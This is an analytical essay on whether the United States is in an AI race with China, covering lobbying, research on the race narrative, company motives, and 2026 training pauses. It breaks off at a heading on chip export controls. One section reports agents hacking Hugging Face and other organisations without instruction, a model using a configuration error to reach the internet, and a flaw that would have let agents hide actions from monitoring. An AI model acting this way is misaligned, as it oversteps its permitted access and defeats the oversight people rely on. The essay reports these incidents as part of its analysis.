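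The fullest history of these changes is Transformer's 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Its writer, Yi-Ling Lu, discloses two interests in the story. The article draws on a research paper that Lu and Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, wrote with two other people about how the technology industry used the race to get policies it wanted. Transformer's main funder, the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), also funded several of the organisations that Lu believes shaped American policy on China.

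### A race for leadership

In July 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The American defence and technology industries noticed immediately. The defence contractor Booz Allen and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote in a sponsored article in The Atlantic that the United States was "at the precipice of another defining moment in history". They expected the contest to matter at least as much as the space race.

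From 2017 onward, Sam Altman of OpenAI repeatedly told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", according to an April 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, as retold in Futurism's *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched "Insane" Plan*. He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government money to keep up. When officials asked for his source, he answered, "I've heard things." One official looked into the claim and concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

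Some later versions of the story make stronger claims. Kanchwala (2026), in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*, writes that intelligence agencies found no evidence of a Chinese project, whereas Futurism and Transformer attribute that conclusion to a single anonymous official. The account appeared nine years after the first conversations. If it is accurate, the claim of a race to general intelligence is nearly as old as American alarm about China's plan, and one of its early sources was a company seeking money to build general intelligence.

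Farrow and Marantz also describe a "countries plan" that OpenAI's leaders discussed in 2017. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, considered playing world powers such as China and Russia against each other, perhaps in a bidding war for OpenAI's technology. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and later a co-founder of Anthropic, called the idea a "prisoner's dilemma, where all of the nations need to give us funding". OpenAI dropped the plan after some employees threatened to quit. The company disputes this history. PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan* reports that OpenAI says the discussions were about ways to encourage cooperation between nations, while The New Yorker says it reviewed documents from the time that show the plan was real.

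In public, the race was about more ordinary technologies. Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate in 2018, after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He warned of "a real strategic and competitive threat" from Chinese technology companies, and said the United States would fall behind them if it restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition. His argument didn't depend on general intelligence and could apply to any product that a legislature might regulate and a Chinese company might sell. Two years earlier, Transformer recalls, Zuckerberg had jogged around Tiananmen Square while courting the Chinese government.

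Military officials and their suppliers wanted more AI in the armed forces. In 2019 the defence secretary, Mark Esper, cited China's ambitions when he called on technology companies to work with the military. Alexandr Wang, who ran the data-labelling company Scale AI, later told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI, and that the country that fitted new technology into its forces fastest would win. The Pentagon's annual request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Some of that rise probably had nothing to do with lobbying, since AI improved enormously in those three years.

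The idea gained official standing in 2021 with the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired. "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans," the commissioners wrote. They asked for more federal research money, a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's spending on AI, closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial suppliers, and tighter controls on exports of chip-making equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration broadly restricted sales of advanced chips to China.

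Wired magazine credits Jason Matheny, among others, with the groundwork for those restrictions. He had worked for the Commission and, before that, had studied existential risk at Oxford, so at least one influential official had long thought about extreme outcomes from technology. But the public argument was still about who would lead in AI, and the Commission's proposals would have made sense to someone who had never heard of AGI.

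### The turn to general intelligence

The release of ChatGPT changed what people thought AI could soon do. In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025), an article for The Wire China, Cambridge professor Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the risks of frontier AI, traces the American claim of a race to AGI to the period after that release. Transformer dates the change inside the Biden administration to the same period, when officials became familiar with the ideas of "short timelines" (AGI is imminent), "fast takeoffs" (it will arrive suddenly) and decisive strategic advantage. These are the first three premises of the argument for racing, in the same order. The agreement on dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because Ó hÉigeartaigh and Lu wrote the 2026 paper together.

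Better evidence comes from two Axios reporters, Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen, who described their background conversations with Biden's senior officials in January 2025. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes their account at length. The officials worried about ethics, misinformation and lost jobs, but every conversation came back to China, and they calculated every move "to keep China from beating us to the AI punch". Unnamed officials have less reason to perform for voters or donors, so this suggests real conviction. But the wording is the reporters' paraphrase, and the "punch" might mean general intelligence or simply better AI. Katzke and Futerman judged at about the same time that a general technological lead was still the dominant goal in American politics. Both accounts can be right if the fear of losing a race to AGI was strong among a few dozen advisers and weak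 elsewhere.

Senate testimony from the period fits that reading. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) identifies recurring ideas in testimony from the "Oversight of AI" hearings of 2023 and 2024. One is what the paper calls "AI nationalism", the belief that American companies promote the country's culture, values and interests by building AI. China came up in the hearings as an example of how not to regulate. One speaker cautioned the senators against "adopting regulations that China has put in place", an argument about government control rather than about how close China is to general intelligence.

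The race to AGI became a public argument during 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that in March the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen complained that American AI laboratories were badly protected against foreign spies. The magazine compared AGI with the atomic bomb, whose secrets Soviet agents had stolen from Los Alamos. Aschenbrenner's series of essays, *Situational Awareness*, followed in June. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), people in Silicon Valley had talked for years about a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, but the idea "hit the mainstream" with these essays. In November, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended such a programme to Congress.

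Aschenbrenner called for a trillion-dollar programme of data centres and power stations to beat China. But he described the Chinese Communist Party *waking up* to AGI as something still to come. His case for racing therefore rested largely on a forecast of what the Chinese government would do once it understood the stakes. Later speakers often presented that forecast as already true.

Dario Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* turned the argument into a diplomatic plan for a coalition of democracies. He credited the idea of an "entente" to a draft from RAND, a research organisation that advises the American government. The allies would scale up AI quickly and keep advanced chips from their rivals. They would then offer authoritarian countries a share of the economic benefits in return for political change, and confront those that refused with a superior military.

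By the end of 2024, the argument had reached the incoming administration. In December, *Sam Altman backs Donald Trump to help America defeat China* (Pringle, 2024) reported Altman's optimism about AI under Trump. Days before the inauguration, Altman told Trump in a 25-minute phone call that the industry would achieve AGI during his term, according to three people familiar with the call (The Japan Times, 2025). Altman was preparing an announcement that would put OpenAI at the centre of the administration's AI plans, and the promise of AGI within four years gave Trump a reason to care.

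### From general intelligence to market share

Trump took office on 20 January 2025 and revoked Biden's executive order on AI the same day. The Chinese company DeepSeek also released R1 that day, a model good enough to prompt new calls for deregulation. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said that R1 showed how competitive the race was and that Trump had been right to rescind the order, which he said hampered American companies regardless of whether China would do the same.

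The next day Scale AI ran a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post, addressed to the president, with the headline "America Must Win the AI War". A code at the bottom led to a letter from Wang about China's growing abilities, with a five-point plan for winning. Altman had told Trump about general intelligence before he became president, but Wang's headline didn't mention it, and readers could take "war" to mean whatever seemed most alarming.

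In March, companies sent the administration comments on its forthcoming AI Action Plan. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes OpenAI's warning about a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". That was the target year in the Chinese plan that had started the alarm in 2017. Transformer counted more than thirty mentions of China in OpenAI's submission and found that OpenAI invoked China in every policy proposal. Anthropic wrote that China was trying to build powerful AI systems with both civilian and military uses. Google used milder language, describing a "global AI competition" in which "policy decisions will determine the outcome".

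Over the following months, members of the administration changed what counted as winning the race. For Sacks, the United States wins if "the world runs on the American technology stack", meaning American chips, cloud services and models. Another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, called the expectation that AGI was close a harmful distraction that had been "effectively proven wrong". The AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, opens by describing a race for global dominance, which it aims to win through wide adoption of American technology. Phenomenal World (2025) gives a commercial explanation for the change, arguing that American technology companies looked for growth abroad because they had reached the limit of what they could earn while controls restricted their chip sales.

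The older meaning survived alongside the new one. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) describes a September 2025 event at which Amodei said that selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su, who runs the chip-maker AMD, agreed that the most advanced chips should stay under control, but saw an opportunity to spread American technology around the world. Both wanted the United States to win, but selling chips widely helps it win the race Su described and may make it lose the one Amodei described if the buyers include Chinese AI laboratories.

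### What researchers have established about the narrative

Academics began to study talk of an AI race almost as soon as it started. In a five-page conference paper, *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) separated the effects of talking about a race from the effects of running one. They argued that the talk alone could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and raise the risk of conflict, and they looked for other ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation. Their argument was theoretical, and they didn't measure whether the talk had changed anyone's behaviour. They also accepted that the rhetoric partly reflected "real shifts in strategy", including China's announcement of its ambitions.

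Ó hÉigeartaigh became more sceptical, and in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) he attacks the idea of a race for decisive strategic advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes a passage, apparently from this paper, which describes the story of a US-China race for global dominance as having begun as a fiction and remaining one "in significant regards". According to the passage, a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and almost all those promoting the strong version of the story are in the West. In practice, it adds, the race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

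How far this is true depends on Chinese intentions, and someone who studies public statements could miss a secret programme. The qualification "in significant regards" also matters, because a story can be false about AGI but true about technological leadership.

That distinction helps make sense of a finding that otherwise seems to count against Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument. *Great power competition for global leadership in artificial intelligence (AI)* (Landwehr-Matlé, Oppermann and Lambach, 2026), a study by researchers at German universities published by Cambridge University Press, compared how the United States, China and the European Union describe AI. It used government documents and strategy papers to reconstruct each power's account of what it wants, how it sees its rivals and why it competes. The results reinforced the expectation of an intensifying race between the United States and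 China for global leadership, with the EU closer to a bystander. They also suggest that a desire for status may be one cause of the race.

If official Chinese documents also point to competition for leadership, the race in that sense is not just an American invention. But governments write strategies partly to impress readers at home and abroad, so these documents are better evidence of how the Chinese government wants to be seen than of what it privately plans.

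*Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) reviews the academic and policy literature that compares the rivalry with the Cold War. It attributes the comparison mainly to securitisation, the process by which officials and commentators come to treat a subject as a matter of national survival. AI is prone to this because the same system can have civilian and military uses. The review also covers critics' objections that the narrative exaggerates China's abilities, serves technology firms and defence contractors, feeds militarisation, damages cooperation, and leaves out much of the world by focusing on two powers. A literature review shows which arguments scholars make, but several critics repeating the same argument does not add evidence for it.

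The research closest to the question of motive is *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Coleman Snell and Hashim. It is a preprint on SSRN, and Rendall and colleagues still cited it as unpublished in October 2026. According to Lu's account in Transformer, its evidence consists of testimony to Congress, submissions to government, advertisements and essays, along with information about who funded which organisation, who held which government contract and who moved between companies and public office.

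This record is strong evidence that companies used the race to support their requests, but much weaker evidence that the requests worked. When a company asks for a larger defence budget and the budget grows, the company may have persuaded officials, or officials may already have wanted to spend more. Telling which happened would require comparing, for example, similar proposals with and without a mention of China, or officials' views before and after they met the lobbyists. Career links are also hard to interpret. A person who moves from a think tank to the White House may bring an idea along, or may have been chosen because officials there already held it.

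*How national narratives drive AI policy* (Yang, Luengo Palomino and colleagues, 2026) compares the United States, China and the EU. It traces differences in their AI policies to long-standing stories that each society tells about its identity and the role of government in technology, as well as to economic interests. On this view, lobbying does not fully explain the talk of a race, because a lobbyist who mentions China is drawing on beliefs that the audience already holds. However, it is hard to observe a national narrative separately from the policies it is supposed to explain.

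### How much self-interest explains

The commercial argument against the race is that the people who talk about it most tend to profit from it. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies, calls the idea of an arms race with China "a critical asset for US AI firms" because it brings them government patronage. Samm Sacks, who studies China at the think tank New America, told Transformer it is an open secret in Washington that attaching the word "China" to anything gets it done.

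Transformer's account makes it possible to set requests beside interests:

| Who | What they asked for | What they stood to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Palantir | More Pentagon spending on AI | Defence contracts, eventually worth up to $10 billion |
| Scale AI | More Pentagon spending on AI | Defence contracts, including one of $249 million in 2022 |
| OpenAI | Faster building of data centres, more use of AI by government, looser copyright rules | Lower costs and a very large customer |
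| Nvidia | Looser chip controls | Sales in China |
| Anthropic | Tighter chip controls | A handicap on Chinese competitors |
| Aschenbrenner | A trillion-dollar build-out of data centres and energy | Returns for his fund, which invests in energy, chips and data centres |

Self-interest explains the requests in the table well, since each one suits the party that made it. Nvidia and Anthropic drew opposite conclusions about chips from the same race. If the race were a fixed set of facts with clear implications, the people who believe in it would probably agree more about what to do.

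Self-interest explains beliefs less well, because a speaker can gain from a claim and also believe it. Aschenbrenner is the clearest example. After publishing his essays, he started a hedge fund that reportedly came to manage more than $1.5 billion. Someone who had invented the race as a sales pitch might have done that, but so would someone who sincerely expected superintelligence within a few years and wanted to own shares in whatever it required. The fund gave him a financial reason not to change his mind later, but it doesn't show that he was insincere when he wrote the essays.

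The evidence about OpenAI's early years is more damaging. Leaders who truly feared that an authoritarian state would get AGI first would be unlikely to consider a bidding war that included China and Russia. If The New Yorker's account of the "countries plan" is accurate, some of OpenAI's leaders saw rivalry between states as a source of funding while Altman was warning officials about China. But Brockman's ideas do not prove what Altman believed, and neither man's views in 2017 establish what OpenAI's leaders thought in 2025, when they had much stronger AI systems and Chinese competitors had begun to catch up.

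A better test of sincerity is whether people support policies that cost them money. Anthropic is the usual example, and it passes only in part. Amodei's opposition to selling chips to China put him at odds with much of the industry, including the trade association that represents Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. But Anthropic doesn't sell chips, and export controls mainly hurt chip-makers and Chinese developers, so supporting them may cost it nothing. In 2025 Anthropic also endorsed a California law that imposes safety and transparency duties on frontier developers. Anthropic must comply with the law too, but the added cost is modest because it had already adopted similar practices. Current Affairs, a left-wing magazine, points out that Amodei also uses the Chinese threat to justify supplying AI to American defence and intelligence agencies, which are paying customers.

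Some of the most influential people in bringing the race into American politics were not selling AI products. Open Philanthropy, whose stated concern is global catastrophic risk, funded RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, two research organisations that Transformer credits with shaping the Biden administration's thinking. It also funded a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. The foundation had earlier granted OpenAI $30 million and had close links with Anthropic, but profit is a poor explanation for its interest in AGI. People who worried that superintelligence might escape human control had their own reasons to care who would build it first.

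The charge of self-interest also doesn't explain why the argument persuaded its audience. Zuckerberg could warn senators about Chinese competitors in 2018 because many senators already feared China, whatever they thought of Facebook. Biden's officials had no contracts to win, yet they returned to the subject in private conversations. Companies supplied many of the words and most of the policy requests, but their audience had already largely made up its mind about China, if not about the technology.

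## What drives the American companies that pursue general intelligence?

Private companies do most of the AI development in the United States, so a race with China can drive it only by changing what those companies decide. They also have motives unrelated to China. Some of their founders wanted to build general intelligence before American officials worried much about Chinese AI, and many of their leaders believe that superintelligence is close. The companies also compete fiercely with each other and stand to make a great deal of money. Each of these motives, like a race with China, is a reason to build quickly, so we can't tell from rapid development alone which one matters most. The events of 2026 are more informative, because accidents with the companies' own systems gave them a reason to slow down.

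### Aims older than the China argument

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build general intelligence, and Google bought it in 2014. OpenAI followed in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory that promised to develop AI to benefit humanity as a whole. The Chinese plan that alarmed Washington appeared in July 2017, so it can't be why either laboratory was founded.

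OpenAI's founders saw Google as their competitor. In a May 2015 email to Elon Musk, which became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman wrote that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI also treats the race as one between projects. It promises to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that comes close to general intelligence before it does.

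A company's founding aims are weak evidence of its present motives, because its reasons for pursuing the same mission can change. Altman was reportedly citing China to intelligence officials by 2017. The founding dates show only that the companies did not need a Chinese competitor to start pursuing general intelligence.

### Belief in a coming singularity

In *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay from June 2025, Altman wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He expected superintelligence to arrive through steady improvement that would feel manageable to people living through it, and he didn't want any one person, company or country to hold too much of it. He had already written that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI and was beginning to aim beyond it, at superintelligence, as *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* records. Safe Superintelligence,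 co-founded by the former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever, describes superintelligence as its only goal and product. Meta has also set up a laboratory to pursue superintelligence.

Executives have a reason to make such statements to investors, so actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence of what they believe. In November 2026 Anthropic introduced a 14-day waiting period during which it will not use a new frontier model to build later ones, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). The rule is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, the feedback behind an intelligence explosion. A company that thought this feedback negligible would gain little from the rule except publicity. UNN also reports a METR study from the same month, which found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. A larger *k* in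 the growth equation could double the speed without stronger feedback, so the finding is not proof of an intelligence explosion.

People who expect a singularity have reasons to hurry even without a foreign rival. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Expecting a singularity can also make China seem more dangerous, because it supplies the first two premises of the argument for racing. When someone both believes in a singularity and fears China, the belief and the fear are therefore hard to separate.

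### Rivalry and revenue

In a 2023 pitch to investors, Anthropic argued that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would gain a lead that no competitor could close. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites the pitch as an example of the belief that automated AI research will make a lead permanent. The pitch applies the argument about decisive strategic advantage to companies instead of countries. If Anthropic's executives believed it, they had reason to think that losing to OpenAI or Google could end their business as surely as losing to a Chinese laboratory.

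The leading American companies' closest rivals were also American. In September 2026, the newsletter writer Alberto argued in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that OpenAI and Anthropic dominated progress at the frontier and that others would struggle to catch them. If either company is delayed, the other is therefore likely to be the first competitor to benefit.

After their first-quarter results, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned a combined $725 billion in capital spending for 2026, 77 per cent more than the $410 billion they spent in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). Fortune and SiliconANGLE reported in July that Amazon had since raised its plan to about $220 billion and Alphabet, Google's parent company, to between $195 billion and $205 billion. These totals include warehouses, ordinary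 cloud computing and the running of existing AI products, so they are not budgets for building general intelligence.

Figures for the laboratories' revenue are less certain. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported on 29 September that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion, while The Business Times had reported just over $40 billion in mid-August. Such a large increase in under seven weeks may partly reflect different ways of counting. Reuters, citing one source, reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. An annualised figure leaves out costs and extends revenue from a recent period over a full year, so for a fast-growing company it is usually well above what customers paid over the past twelve months.

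Even allowing for large errors, customers' payments can justify much of the computing power these companies buy, and investors have been willing to fund more. Anthropic's stock market debut on 19 November raised $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has acknowledged the pull of money, describing the trillions of dollars at stake in AI as a "trap" in a January 2026 essay, according to Quartz.

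None of this proves that profit explains all of the spending. Investors may be paying for products that already sell or for a possible stake in superintelligence, and a share price doesn't show which.

### Hype, doctrine and sincere belief

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, treats belief and money as parts of one process. Ordinary hype fades quickly because a product soon arrives or disappoints. "Deep hype" promises to transform civilisation at some undefined time, so nobody can check the promise now, and investment continues. The promise spreads through what he calls sociotechnical fictions, which are imagined technologies that people encounter in metaphors, scenarios, prototypes and technical documents. People fail to recognise them as fiction because they carry the authority of science.

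On this account, venture capitalists speculate by imagining new industries, buying shares in companies without profits, and betting on technology that does not yet exist. They also make an ethical bet by backing projects that claim to safeguard humanity's future, which turns an extreme financial risk into a duty. Belsunces Gonçalves lists nine kinds of uncertainty that sustain the promise of general intelligence, including geopolitical uncertainty. A race with China would then be one of many parts of the sales pitch.

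The theory helps explain how companies could raise record sums for something that has no agreed definition. But it is hard to refute, because we would see continued investment whether the promise were empty or the investors were right. The paper is theoretical and relies on public statements, so it can't show how much money investors would have withheld without the fiction. Some of the promises also have dates. Observers will soon be able to check Amodei's statement that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. Paying customers also now give the companies a motive that doesn't depend on a distant future.

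*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* classifies what experts believe but does not explain why they believe it. In the "dominance doctrine", superintelligence arrives soon and gives its developer a decisive strategic advantage. In the "extinction doctrine", superintelligence arrives just as soon, but people lose control of it. In the "replacement doctrine", AI takes over much human work without overturning the existing economic and military order.

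People who hold the first doctrine should care a great deal about China, those who hold the second should want everyone to slow down, and the third is compatible with ordinary commercial competition. The paper acknowledges that many experts hedge. Amodei, for example, has called for democracies to gain military superiority through AI, warned that people could lose control of it, and built a company that sells it to businesses. His stated beliefs could support almost any pace of development, so we have to look at what he and his competitors did.

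### What happened when caution became expensive

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being instructed to attack it. Anthropic then reviewed 141,000 of its own test runs and found that its Claude models had broken into three organisations. Google and Meta disclosed similar incidents.

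OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, while it strengthened its monitoring and the barriers around its test systems. It also held back its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. In a separate statement, OpenAI said the pause had not halted all research. Anthropic also suspended some reinforcement learning, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Mills and Sabin (2026) noted in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that the company had previously said it wouldn't need to pause if it followed its safety guardrails.

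In September a research model at OpenAI exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before restarting, it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found several previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed. OpenAI also halted the rollout of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns.

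| Company | What it held back | For how long | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | Resumed in August |
| OpenAI | Largest planned training run | Until 28 August | Restarted |
| Anthropic | Some reinforcement learning | Temporary | Unclear whether all of it has resumed |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 11 days | Resumed on 1 October |
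| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No end date announced | Shelved in September |
| Anthropic | Initial training of its next model | At least six weeks | Delayed until January 2027 or later |

OpenAI's training pauses were short, and outsiders can't confirm that the problems have been fixed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found further weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

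Anthropic's latest delay differs from the others because Amodei says no incident prompted it. He announced it on 30 November, and ABC News reported it that day in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The company used the time to move staff to safety work and fix more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems.

Alberto mentions readers who saw Amodei's original call to slow down as marketing ahead of the share sale. The state-run newspaper China Daily described the call as a response to Chinese competition, meant partly to keep investors enthusiastic, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. The November delay doesn't fit the marketing theory well. Anthropic had already sold its shares, and the price had fallen below the $83 offer price the week before, so a company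 concerned only with its investors would hardly have wanted to announce a late product then. But a reputation for safety may also help sales, and a six-week delay is a small sacrifice.

Companies in an urgent race with China would be reluctant to stop at all, so the pauses are evidence against the strongest version of the claim. The halt to GPT-6.1 Astra is weaker evidence, because a company can keep a model from the public and still use it for research.

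The short pauses are harder to interpret, because a company afraid of China and a company afraid of its American competitors would both hurry back to work. Amodei recommends a waiting period of 60 to 90 days for new models, but Anthropic adopted one of 14 days, a difference that UNN attributes to investors' demands for new models and competition between laboratories. A company that produced three frontier models a year would wait a total of six weeks at 14 days each, or six to nine months at 60 to 90 days each. If waiting stopped all progress, the longer period could erase an American lead over China of about six months within a year. Research continues during the wait, so the loss would be smaller. Fear of China may have played some part in the choice of 14 days, but competition among American companies is the simpler explanation.

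### The limit in Amodei's plan

*We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, gives two reasons for slowing down. Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer because it now helps build its successors. He also fears that within six to twelve months, a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the whole internet.

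He proposes three steps. Companies would first admit independent evaluators with access much like an employee's, and Anthropic committed to this at once. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Training would continue throughout, but more slowly.

The second step of Amodei's proposal, coordination, suggests that Anthropic is worried about commercial competition as well as China. If China were its only worry, it could slow down alone for as long as the American lead lasted. Amodei wants coordination because it would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", though he acknowledges that parts of it are legally difficult and need government support. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Hassabis backed his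 proposal, but President Trump rejected it, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

Amodei writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies are ahead of China, because otherwise projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would overtake them. To widen that lead, he asks Washington to withhold advanced chips, stop smuggling and prevent unauthorised distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* quotes his aim of a lead "as large as possible". He gave the same reason in November, when he wrote that stopping AI development was undesirable partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

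The limit is easy to put into numbers. Let *L* be the lead in months, and let the leader work at a fraction *f* of its normal pace while the follower continues at full speed. The lead shrinks by 1 − *f* each month, so it lasts

L / (1 − f) months

If the leader has a six-month lead and slows to half the normal pace, the follower catches up after a year. At 80 per cent of the normal pace, it takes two and a half years. In both cases the leader has given up six months of progress by then, so the total slowdown Amodei allows equals the lead, however the leader spreads it out. He hopes for "even an extra year or two" to make AI safer, but a lead of about six months doesn't provide that much time unless China slows down too.

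If American companies slowed down, Chinese laboratories might too, because they would have less to copy. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an analysis from December 2026, compares Chinese laboratories to cyclists riding in a leader's slipstream. They learn from the outputs of American models, copy methods that American researchers have already proved, and buy training materials that others paid to develop. The analysis estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow in this way.

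Suppose that when the leader slows to half its normal pace, the follower slows to three-quarters of its own. A six-month lead then lasts two years, during which the leader gives up a year of progress. According to the analysis, limiting American companies' computing power would shrink their lead but probably not eliminate it. Delaying the release of finished models might even widen it. These are forecasts, since nobody has tried a long slowdown, and Chinese laboratories with less to copy might put more effort into original research.

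### How large a lead is enough?

In December 2026 Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI development and regulation at the research organisation GovAI, replied to Amodei in ChinaTalk. When she visited Washington, several people had told her that tighter controls on China would give the United States a large enough lead to slow down comfortably. She asked how large that lead was, and nobody had a clear answer. She concluded that the answer, judging from American policy, was that larger was always better. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, had also asked, the day after Amodei's essay appeared, which abilities the lead would be in, how large it would be and how long it would last.

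The objection is valid, because a country that wants the largest possible lead will never have any of it to spare for a slowdown. Amodei's figures suggest a partial answer, since slowing down for one or two years would require a lead at least that long if China kept going. But he doesn't set that as a threshold, and a lead of only that length would be gone by the end of the slowdown.

Qian thinks the missing number is mostly a psychological problem. American models have stayed ahead in evaluations, yet people keep finding other reasons to believe that China is about to win. She examines six of these reasons, including China's supposed advantages in talent, electricity and data.

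She accepts that prominent researchers have returned to China but denies that this is a general trend. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of what American ones do and have less computing power for experiments. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic. The figures show that the United States keeps most of the researchers it attracts, but they give little information about those who never left China. DeepSeek's achievements with so small a staff might also worry an American reader.

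China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Qian replies that industry uses almost two-thirds of it and that China has less per person. The per-person figure doesn't matter here, because a data centre needs spare power and a grid connection whatever the population. Her better argument is that electricity is useless for AI without advanced chips and memory, which China lacks. Cheap power lets Chinese companies run less efficient chips, but it doesn't make up for the shortage of good ones, and that would still be true if the American industry slowed down.

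Qian disputes the argument that China's surveillance and control of the internet give its laboratories more data to train on. She points out that only about 1.1 per cent of web content is in Chinese and that Chinese platforms rarely share their data, so laboratories in both countries start with much the same, mostly Western, material. Raw data also matters less than it did. She cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a model's abilities, took about 5 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power in early 2024 and would take 55 per cent by late 2026. Post-training needs specialised data, and the Chinese industry that produces it is still young.

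Her replies weaken the idea that China has a hidden advantage that would let it overtake the United States during a short slowdown. They don't show that a slowdown would be safe, which depends on how fast Chinese laboratories could continue without a leader to follow. Her diagnosis helps explain why people keep making the argument even when the American lead looks strong. Capelouto (2026), in *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash*, describes China as an "all-purpose bogeyman" against slowing down, and China can be used that way even if it isn't close behind.

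### Where China changed a decision

Concern about China most clearly influences what Anthropic asks of governments and how much caution Amodei will recommend. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Anthropic's head of national security policy says that the race to the frontier depends on power, talent and chips, and that this is partly why the company presses for export controls and easier permits to build AI infrastructure. Anthropic would benefit from cheaper and faster construction anyway, so its support for easier permits is weak evidence that China motivates it. Amodei's proposed limit on slowing down is stronger evidence, because he ties the length of a slowdown to China's progress, and a person worried only about accidents would have no reason to do that. However, the limit is only part of a proposal, and no company has yet slowed down enough to reach it.

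The founders of DeepMind and OpenAI decided to pursue general intelligence before 2017, and China does not appear to have caused that decision. Customers, investors and American competitors are enough to explain most of the spending. The pauses followed security failures, except for Anthropic's latest, which was meant to prevent them. OpenAI restarted training after repairing its defences, and the reasons it gave concerned security. Its executives may also have worried about Chinese laboratories, but they would have had much the same reason to hurry if Anthropic had been their only competitor.

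## Do US chip export controls follow from a race to general intelligence?

Since October 2022, American companies have needed a licence to sell China advanced AI chips or the machines that make them. A government racing to general intelligence would probably restrict these sales, but so would one that only wanted to hold back the Chinese military. The controls therefore don't prove that the United States is in such a race, though people who believe it is often cite them as proof. The details of the rules, and the times Washington relaxed them, help to distinguish the two motives.

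### How the controls work

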